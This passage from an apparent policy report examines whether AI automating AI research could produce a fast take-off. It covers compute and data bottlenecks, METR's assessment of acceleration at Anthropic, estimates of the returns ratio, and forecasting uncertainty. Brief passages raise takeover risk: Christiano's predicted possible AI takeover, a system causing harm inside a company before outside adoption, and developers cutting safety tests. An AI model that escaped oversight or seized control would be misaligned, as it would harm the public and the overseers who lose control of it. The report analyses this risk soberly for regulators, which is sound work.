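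*IdeaTaste* (2026) scores more than 90,000 AI research proposals against papers that people published in 2026. Six models wrote the proposals from the literature available in 2025. The models found the directions that each field took but rarely the concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human ones on expected success. AI proposals with ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst, so the models had probably not found good opportunities that people had overlooked.

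AI agents also run into problems when they carry out a project. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study in which agents worked on the research questions behind unpublished conference papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the experimental set-up but kept going with approaches that had obviously failed. Salvaggio's explanation is that recent training has mostly improved work that a computer can mark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

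However, Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. This is a better test than whether they agree with experts, but predicting the result of a well-defined experiment is easier than deciding what to work on for a year.

Even if AI systems remained poor at judging which ideas to pursue, this might not slow research very much. If people kept choosing the projects, and choosing took 5 per cent of the work, research could still become up to 20 times as fast. A company could instead let AI systems pursue many mediocre ideas and keep the few that worked, but the extra experiments would need far more compute, which would make the compute bottleneck worse.

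### Training and testing take time

Ord argues that models of an intelligence explosion have neglected generation time, which is how long each round of AI self-improvement takes. A round can take seconds if an AI system only rewrites the software tools around itself, months if it improves the way a company trains its next model, and decades if it involves developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology.

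The feedback equation leaves out generation time, so when r is above 1, software quality in the equation becomes infinite on a definite date. On a graph, that date is a vertical asymptote, a line the curve approaches ever more steeply without crossing.

Suppose instead that every turn takes three months. Four turns fit into a year, and each adds a finite improvement, so software quality is still finite at the end of every year. The same is true if turns get shorter but never fall below some minimum, even one day. An asymptote requires infinitely many turns before a fixed date, so the time per turn has to approach zero.

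The time each turn takes also has to approach zero fast enough to produce an asymptote. If the first turn takes six months and each later turn takes half as long as the previous one, all of them fit into a year. If the second turn instead takes one half of six months, the third one third, the fourth one quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote. The size of each improvement matters little. A fixed gain per turn produces an asymptote if the turns keep halving in length, but no finite gain does if their length stays constant.

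Growth can outpace every exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. As an extreme example, suppose that software quality starts at 2 and is squared every three months. It reaches 4, then 16, then 256, then 65,536 after one year, and about 10^77 after two. An exponential multiplies by the same factor every year. The factor here keeps rising, so the sequence eventually overtakes any exponential, though it is finite on every date.

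*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a continuous equation with a delay. In this model, the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on today's best software, but the research workforce runs on software from some months ago, because deployment takes time. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents software quality from reaching infinity in finite time, whatever the value of r.

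With Chan and colleagues' parameters and a three-month delay, the logarithm of software quality doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. For example, if quality had already doubled ten times, a roughly thousandfold gain, it would reach twenty doublings, a roughly millionfold gain, about six months later.

The delay also matters long before the equation reaches infinity. Solved numerically with these values, the equation gives a tenfold acceleration three years or more after full automation, compared with about a year and a half without the delay. Once software doubles every few weeks, a workforce running on three-month-old software is several doublings out of date.

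This applies only if every improvement has to wait. Li and colleagues exclude systems that also have an instantaneous feedback channel, and real companies have some fairly quick channels. They can improve an existing model with further training, or give it better tools, without starting another large training run. More efficient training would also shorten the large runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go, and Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements unless the underlying model also changes.

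Testing adds to the time needed to produce each new generation of AI, but a company has more control over testing time than over training time. A training run needs a certain amount of computation, whereas a developer in a race can shorten its safety tests or use a system internally before the tests are finished.

Ord thinks a plausible explosion would have several phases. The generation time would first fall from human towards machine speed, and growth would accelerate. It would then reach a minimum, and progress would continue at a steady but much faster rate until it approached some ceiling. This minimum rules out the asymptote, but take-off could still be fast and dangerous. A steady tenfold speed-up, for example, would bring a decade of progress at the old pace every year.

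### Data and the physical world

AI systems have learned largely from internet text and from demonstrations by experts. Chan and colleagues report that, on current trends, new internet data will arrive too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of AI progress. People may also struggle to give useful demonstrations to systems that are better than they are.

Developers already have a partial substitute in mathematics and coding. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the model learns from its successes. Much of AI research suits this method, because an agent can change training code, run it and measure the effect. The method works less well in fields such as biology, where feedback may be slow, noisy or expensive.

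AI could become extremely good at making AI more efficient but remain mediocre at other things. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make current systems excel in fields with no clear way to rate their output. The feedback loop could therefore run to its end without producing superintelligence.

Physical limits might also slow research that needs laboratories, machines or factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a model that combines cognitive labour with physical labour and equipment, with a weight of 0.7 on cognitive labour because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of spending on research and development. In that model, a thousandfold increase in cognitive labour with the same equipment raises research effort about 126-fold (1,000^0.7). This assumes that extra thinking can always partly replace missing equipment.

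*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes but does not show that some physical tasks are true bottlenecks. If machines can't do one of these essential tasks at any cost, the economy still needs people for it, even with unlimited compute. If such tasks exist, they would probably hold back medicine and manufacturing more than software research, which happens almost entirely on computers.

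### Speed limits on progress and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, people's decisions to use those products and the wider spread of that use. They see speed limits at every stage and expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

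Slow adoption could limit the speed-up. One study of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is a major reason. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Even where mistakes do less harm, people may use AI for only a small share of their work. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electrification took about 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factories had to reorganise around it.

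They also think the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. The game-playing system AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but needed more than two decades because safety concerns restricted how much each version could drive.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without a formal decision by their hospitals. That figure doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point about working hours, since a doctor who asks one question a month counts as a user. The reply is much stronger for AI companies, which are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and can use new models immediately. AI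 systems came to write most of the code at these companies within about a year, so slow adoption in hospitals is a poor guide to adoption at AI companies.

The AI Futures Project observes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Self-driving cars may therefore have taken two decades because current AI learns inefficiently from data, and that could improve. The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly people learn, because teenagers have many years of experience of the physical world before their first lesson. It does show that learning to drive doesn't have to take twenty years, but not how soon AI could learn as efficiently as people.

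Narayanan and Kapoor have less evidence about research on AI methods. They note that the number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years without a clear matching increase in progress, and that researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project also expects continuous growth, but much steeper.

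The two sides are partly arguing about different events. Narayanan and Kapoor say their case for slow effects would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast. They may be right about the economy and still be wrong about a fast take-off, which could happen inside a company while most hospitals and factories carried on as before. Slow adoption would offer little protection if the system caused harm before anyone outside the company had adopted it.

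### Which brakes could prevent a fast take-off

To prevent a fast take-off, a constraint must keep progress close to its present pace for years, and AI labour must be unable to ease it. Two of the proposed constraints could meet these conditions. Limited compute could do so if useful experiments had to grow with frontier training runs and AI systems never became much better at learning from small experiments. Tasks that resist automation could do so if people continued to do a third or more of the work in AI research. A take-off might also be prevented if AI systems never learned to improve without automatic marking, because they would fall short of superintelligence, but AI research might still accelerate sharply.

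Generation time is more likely to delay a fast take-off than to stop it, and a shortage of internet data may also delay it while developers find substitutes. Slow adoption delays the effects on the rest of society more than the take-off itself. A σ just below 1, a small amount of remaining human work, or limits on how good software can get would cut the acceleration short, possibly after progress had become ten or more times as fast.

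Constraints that look weak separately can slow research more when combined. In the 100-day project, ten days of human work limit the speed-up to tenfold. If the project also includes ten days of waiting for a training run that nobody can shorten, the limit falls to fivefold. To estimate the combined effect, a regulator would need to know how companies divide their compute, how small a useful experiment can be and how much of the work people still do, and the companies hold most of that information.

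## Measuring how much AI research AI already does

AI companies publish some figures on how far they have automated their own research, and in 2026 Anthropic let outside evaluators examine its internal data. Most of the published figures measure how much work AI has done. A regulator mainly wants to know how much faster AI is improving as a result, which is harder to measure.

### Code and delegated work

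Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI and Google also describe heavy use of AI in their research, but give no comparable numbers.

The share of work that AI leads is more informative than the share of code it writes, since a person may still decide what that code should do. But this share doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI also raises the speed-up by helping with the other 74 per cent, though having to check its output slows people down. The share also depends on how a company divides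 research into tasks. If AI made a hundred small fixes while one researcher designed an important experiment, a simple count of tasks would attribute nearly all the work to AI.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running internal AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes. Because a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. A company can also compare agent-workdays with human workdays, which is easier to picture. Both measures count effort rather than results, so a hundred agents that spent a day on the same failing approach would still add a hundred agent-workdays.

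Companies also ask staff how much more they get done with AI. Technical workers estimated 1.4 to 2 times as much in a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, while Anthropic reported roughly 4 times when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. People are bad at judging this. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but there is little reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed.

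### What eight times as much code is worth

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per person per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Researchers disagree about how much extra research this represents.

Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the other half, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, has not become faster. Under a standard economic formula that gives the two halves equal weight, research output is proportional to the square root of code output. Eight times as much code then means 2.8 times as much research per person. AI progress also depends on compute. If labour and compute have equal weight and the amount of compute stays the same, taking the square root again means that progress is 1.7 times as fast.

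This assumes that a new line of code is as valuable as an old one. AI often writes longer code for the same function, and because code now takes less effort to produce, people build things they would once have skipped, such as extra tests or rarely used dashboards.

| Share of the new output that is as useful as the old | Useful code, before AI = 1 | Research per person | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
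| All | 8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Half | 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| A quarter | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Those who expect a large effect can reasonably reply that if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the time available for the other work, so researchers would need only twice as much code. They are producing eight times as much, so either they have found uses for the extra code or they are wasting a lot of it. Counting lines doesn't show which. Anthropic could answer part of the question by removing redundant lines from samples of old and new code. A randomised trial of how much research people complete with better models would answer more of it.

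### Time horizons

METR measures ability directly, by giving AI models a large set of tasks that people have also attempted. It then calculates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold per year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

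METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as individuals differ from one another. A constant error of this kind would shift every model's horizon by the same factor, leaving the growth rate unchanged.

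An error that grew with task length would change the measured growth rate. For example, if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be even lower. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate because a skilled person has to spend days on each one, and if nobody succeeds, METR has to estimate how long the task would take.

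Time horizons are less informative about work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what to test is a large part of AI research, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a company can give a model any three-day research project. Even on suitable tasks of that length, about half of the attempts fail, and someone has to identify which ones.

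### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

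Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's arrangement with METR as "employee-like access". However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

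The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

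Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could suggest that Claude Mythos was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old rate, but that this explanation fails once unreleased models are included. An outsider with only public data could therefore have missed the acceleration.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80 per cent, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would have reached 1.2 times its old rate, and AI made it about two-thirds faster than that.

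Outsiders can't check that attribution. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust its conclusion that no obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year.

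There is some reason to trust the result, since Mowshowitz says METR had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evaluators were probably not looking for one. The bigger weakness is that the result covers one company and mostly tasks with clear answers.

A doubled pace would also mean that AI is helping individual researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

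1. AI progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing. Today's figure may be about 10 times.

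Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, calls the last figure very uncertain. It is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff have informally reported, but far above the 2.8 times implied by the company's code output. Some of that gap is real, because the code figure stops in June and covers only help with coding. The rest probably comes from the guessed weights in each calculation. A regulator shouldn't try to infer the pace of progress from code output, or code output from the pace of progress.

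### What Anthropic had reported before

METR also reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in the report did not establish it. A staff survey was an important part of the argument, and METR criticised its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More seriously, Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence.

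In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that more likely to be too high than too low, but thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

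The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. With measurements this imprecise, Anthropic could defend a figure above or below 2. It chose the side below the threshold, and readers of the public version couldn't see how close the estimate was.

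### Estimating the returns ratio from history

None of these figures gives the returns ratio, r, which indicates whether progress would accelerate after full automation. Researchers estimate it from past progress. In the feedback equation, software quality grows at a rate of E^λ ÷ A^β. If that rate has been steady for some years, λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of software quality. It follows that

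r = λ/β = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort.

Ho and Whitfill, whose results Chan and colleagues use, estimated r from historical data on three fields of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The three 90 per cent intervals run from 0.727 to 2.094, from 0.380 to 2.708, and from 1.069 to 3.212. Only the last excludes values below 1, so in two of the three fields the data are compatible with a loop that fades. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports an earlier estimate by Erdil and colleagues of 0.83 for computer chess, the area with the best data, with a standard error of 0.15. That suggests a 95 per cent interval from about 0.54 to 1.12, which also includes values above and below 1.

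Estimates of r are too high if progress attributed to researchers came from the growing supply of compute for experiments. They are also too high if they include gains from methods that worked only because training runs kept getting larger, since those gains would not continue on a fixed stock of chips. Estimates are too low if they measure only how efficiently a new system does an old task, since this leaves out new capabilities. Measuring research effort by headcount can also make them too low, because effective effort grows more slowly than headcount if recent hires are less experienced than existing staff.

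The choice of efficiency measure alone can change the answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several published estimates of how fast AI methods have improved. The table combines three of them with the paper's assumption that research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
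| Initial training, an earlier general estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 10 times | 2.1 |

The last figure is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion because AI systems would then work on every stage of research. However, companies have released little of the data needed to check the figure.

### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, from AI that helps with programming to AI that develops AI on its own. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

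The disagreement is hard to interpret. Company researchers know more about their own systems, but people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join those companies. The sample doesn't represent the field, because 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part and some participants came through recommendations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured.

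Their expectations about secrecy are more useful for judging the public evidence. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was competitive advantage. Ten participants mentioned that customers and internal research compete for limited compute. Others thought investors' demand for revenue would force companies to release their models. If those who expect secrecy are right, the time horizons and prices of public models will lag further behind those of the models companies use internally.

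### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The evidence so far shows AI speeding up AI research, but it does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in human staff or compute, and METR measured progress at a company that was adding both.

In the paper, Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to that point, measuring capability in points on Epoch AI's index. Doubling the efficiency of AI methods adds about 4.5 points. The loop keeps going on its own only if those points raise research productivity enough to deliver the next doubling at least as quickly. With r at 1, research productivity must double too, which requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point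 since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research productivity only about 1.5-fold, and the acceleration would fade without more staff or chips.

They stress that this is a rough calculation, and the 9 per cent comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. They also find that the gain per point has been rising. The threshold depends on r. If r were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central range, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent and the loop would already be self-sustaining. But OpenAI's 100-fold shift of compute towards AI coders suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year. If so, r is lower and the threshold higher, unless software progress has sped up equally.

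METR's later findings strengthen the case for a self-sustaining loop but do not prove it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that progress has roughly doubled mainly because of extra AI labour, while compute has grown no faster than before. This contradicts the strongest version of the compute bottleneck, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. He now expects full automation sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

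An acceleration that shows up in measurements might still be temporary. AI is likely to improve some parts of model development much faster than others. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one, making that process almost free would cut the total cost by almost half, and then the gains would stop. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. During a temporary acceleration, a company's figures would look much like the start of an intelligence explosion. To distinguish the two, an evaluator would need to know which parts of the work AI is improving and how much further each can improve.

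## Forecasting when a fast take-off would happen

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world has a little over 8 billion people. Li and colleagues recall this forecast because some researchers now expect the same kind of growth from software.

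The curve was a hyperbola, on which the population doubles every time the remaining years halve. In the table, the curve starts at the actual 1960 population.

| Year | Years left until November 2026 | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 67 | 3 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1993 | 33 | 6 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 2010 | 17 | 12 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2018 | 8 | 24 billion | 7.7 billion |

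If the population had kept to a hyperbola, its growth rate would have risen with its size, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3 per cent in 1993 and 6 per cent in 2010. The actual rate peaked at about 2 per cent in the 1960s and then fell. A larger population no longer meant faster growth, because people had fewer children as they became richer, better educated and more able to get contraception.

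The forecast total was nearly right for 33 years, even though by 1993 the actual growth rate was only half the rate on the forecast curve. Someone who compared only the totals would have had little reason to doubt the forecast until it was badly wrong.

### From a growth rate to a date

The feedback equation for AI gives a date in the same way. For growth of this kind,

time to infinity = 1 ÷ (ε × current growth rate),

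where ε (epsilon) describes how strongly the growth rate rises with size. A hyperbola has an ε of 1, so a growth rate of 1.5 per cent a year gives 67 years. For AI software, ε is λ−β, which is 0.39 with the parameters that Chan and colleagues use. A doubling time of 4.5 months corresponds to continuous growth of 15.4 per cent a month, and the formula gives about 16.7 months.

The earlier example with the same parameters took about 19 months to reach infinity, and its first doubling took the full 4.5 months. Here, 4.5 months is how long a doubling would take at the first day's pace. Because progress accelerates from then on, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. Both readings of the 4.5-month figure are reasonable, but they give dates more than two months apart.

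The model assumes full automation at the start, so its 17 months begin when AI can do all of AI research, not today. It is not an empirical forecast, but its results show how uncertain the date of a take-off would be even if we knew when full automation would arrive. Below, "explosion" means the moment when the equation reaches infinity. No one expects software quality to become infinite, so this moment is best read as the latest time at which the equation could still apply.

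### Uncertain parameters

Progress accelerates only if the returns ratio, r, is above 1, and the historical estimates allow values above and below 1. Li and colleagues turned one of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals for r into a probability distribution, which gives a 74.3 per cent chance of an explosion. If one happens, the median wait after full automation is 17.3 months, but the wait exceeds five years in 15 per cent of cases and ten years in 7.4 per cent.

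If we include the cases with no explosion, the chance of one is about 37 per cent within 17.3 months and about 63 per cent within five years. The choice of interval also matters a great deal. Repeating the calculation with Ho and Whitfill's other two intervals gives a 51 per cent chance of an explosion and a median wait of about 13 months for one, and a 97 per cent chance and a median wait of about 7 months for the other.

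The average wait is infinite, even when we count only the cases that end in an explosion, because r might be just above 1, where the wait becomes enormous.

| Returns ratio, r | Wait after full automation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months |
| 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.1 | 5 years |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
| 1.001 | 536 years |
| 1 or less | no explosion |

Very long waits are unlikely, but their probability falls too slowly to offset their length. Waits of five to ten years have a probability of about 7.6 per cent and last about seven years on average, so they add roughly six months to the overall average. Waits of ten to twenty years are half as likely and twice as long, so they add another six months. Waits of twenty to forty years add the same again, as does each further doubling, so the overall average grows without limit.

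This matters for cost-benefit analysis, which often relies on averages. An analyst could get a finite average by treating every wait of more than 50 years as 50 years, but a limit of 100 years would raise the average by six months, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer either limit. It is safer to use the median, or the chance of an explosion before a particular date.

### Chance

Even if we knew every parameter exactly, the date of a fast take-off would still be uncertain because nobody knows when the next discovery will come. Li and colleagues model this by replacing smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies software quality by the same factor, and better software makes the next one arrive sooner on average. The table uses the same parameters as before and the same initial pace of progress.

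| Effect of each improvement on software quality | Average wait | Range that covers 90% of cases | Chance of an explosion within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost zero |
| Raises it by 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubles it | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

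The date of a fast take-off is much harder to predict if AI research depends on a few breakthroughs than if it depends on thousands of small improvements. When there are many improvements, those that arrive early largely offset those that arrive late, but a single late breakthrough can delay the take-off. Li and colleagues have no data on the size of a typical improvement, and what counts as one improvement is partly a matter of definition.

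As the explosion gets closer, the forecast range narrows in months but stays just as wide relative to the time remaining. If each improvement doubles software quality, the remaining time is between 2.15 and 7.10 times the current doubling time in 90 per cent of cases. That is about 10 to 32 months at a doubling time of 4.5 months, and about 2 to 7 months once the doubling time has fallen to one month. The upper end is 3.3 times the lower end in both cases. This ratio stays constant because each improvement speeds up all later ones by the same factor, which makes the remaining process a faster copy of the whole.

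A good forecaster in this model would also keep changing the date. The average remaining wait starts at 19 months and stays there until the first improvement arrives, so the predicted date slips by a day every day. When that improvement arrives, the average remaining wait drops to 14.5 months. If it takes one month to arrive, the predicted date moves from month 19 to month 15.5. If it takes nine months, the date first slips to month 28 and then moves back to month 23.5. Frequent revisions in both directions therefore don't mean the forecaster is incompetent, but they are a problem for laws that specify a date.

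### The choice of equation

More data could narrow the range for r, but it might not show whether the equation is right. If the equation includes a ceiling on software quality, or even a short fixed delay before each improvement takes effect, it no longer gives a date when growth becomes infinite. The forecast therefore depends partly on which equation the forecaster chooses.

Forecasts of when full automation will arrive have the same problem. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's original method extrapolated METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that people strongly disagree about whether time horizons will grow faster than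 exponentially, and that this can lead to "vastly different predictions".

In May 2026, the best model METR had tested could complete tasks of about 3.1 hours with 80 per cent success. A simple forecast could assume that automating coding requires this time horizon to reach one working year, or 2,000 hours, and that the first doubling takes four months.

| Time that each later doubling takes | Horizon in May 2027 | Date when the horizon reaches one working year |
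|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the one before | 32 hours | June 2028 |
| The same | 25 hours | June 2029 |
| 10% more than the one before | 21 hours | February 2031 |

After a year, the three paths are so close that measurement error could easily hide the difference. Yet the first reaches the milestone more than two and a half years before the last.

The requirement of one working year is also a guess. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any would. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered the requirement from three years to one after a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that judgement alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

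By August, the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. This avoids choosing a required time horizon, but it needs a good estimate of the speed-up, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

### How people react to the forecast

A forecast of a take-off could change when it happens. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity and list it among the limits of AI forecasting. A company that expects a rival to automate AI research next year might buy more chips and shorten its safety tests. If the same forecast frightened governments or the companies' own staff, it might lead to a pause.

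The feedback equation gives a rough estimate of these effects. With a λ of 1.40, a company that permanently moved half of its AI researchers from improving capabilities to safety work would multiply the wait by 2.6, from about 17 months to 44. Doubling the number of chips running AI researchers would instead shorten the wait by the same factor, to about 6 months. These effects are probably too large, because a λ of 1.40 is unusually high and the equation leaves out the compute needed for experiments. But a company could make either decision in an afternoon, and the resulting dates are more than three years apart.

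Li and colleagues also consider a company that moves more of its AI workforce to other work as its systems improve. If the company had moved 47 per cent of that workforce by the time its software was ten times as good as at the start, and 85 per cent by the time it was a thousand times as good, progress would stay exponential and never reach infinity.

Forecasts are also hard to score when people act on them. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test of take-off speed, predicted very rapid progress soon and a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. If developers paused and the prediction didn't come true, we couldn't tell whether it would have been wrong anyway or the pause had changed the outcome.

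Forecasters can partly avoid this by stating conditions, such as "if nobody deliberately slows down". Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because a probability alone doesn't tell decision-makers whether they can change it. Regulators need them even more than other users do, since their own rules could change the date, and a forecast without conditions would have to include a prediction of what they will decide.

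### What experts and superforecasters expect

Since the equation can't give the date of full automation, regulators have to rely on human judgement. Some of the best-documented forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

In a small survey, METR (2025) and the institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. This meant that some two-year period would have to bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured by the extra computing power that older methods would have needed to match it. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

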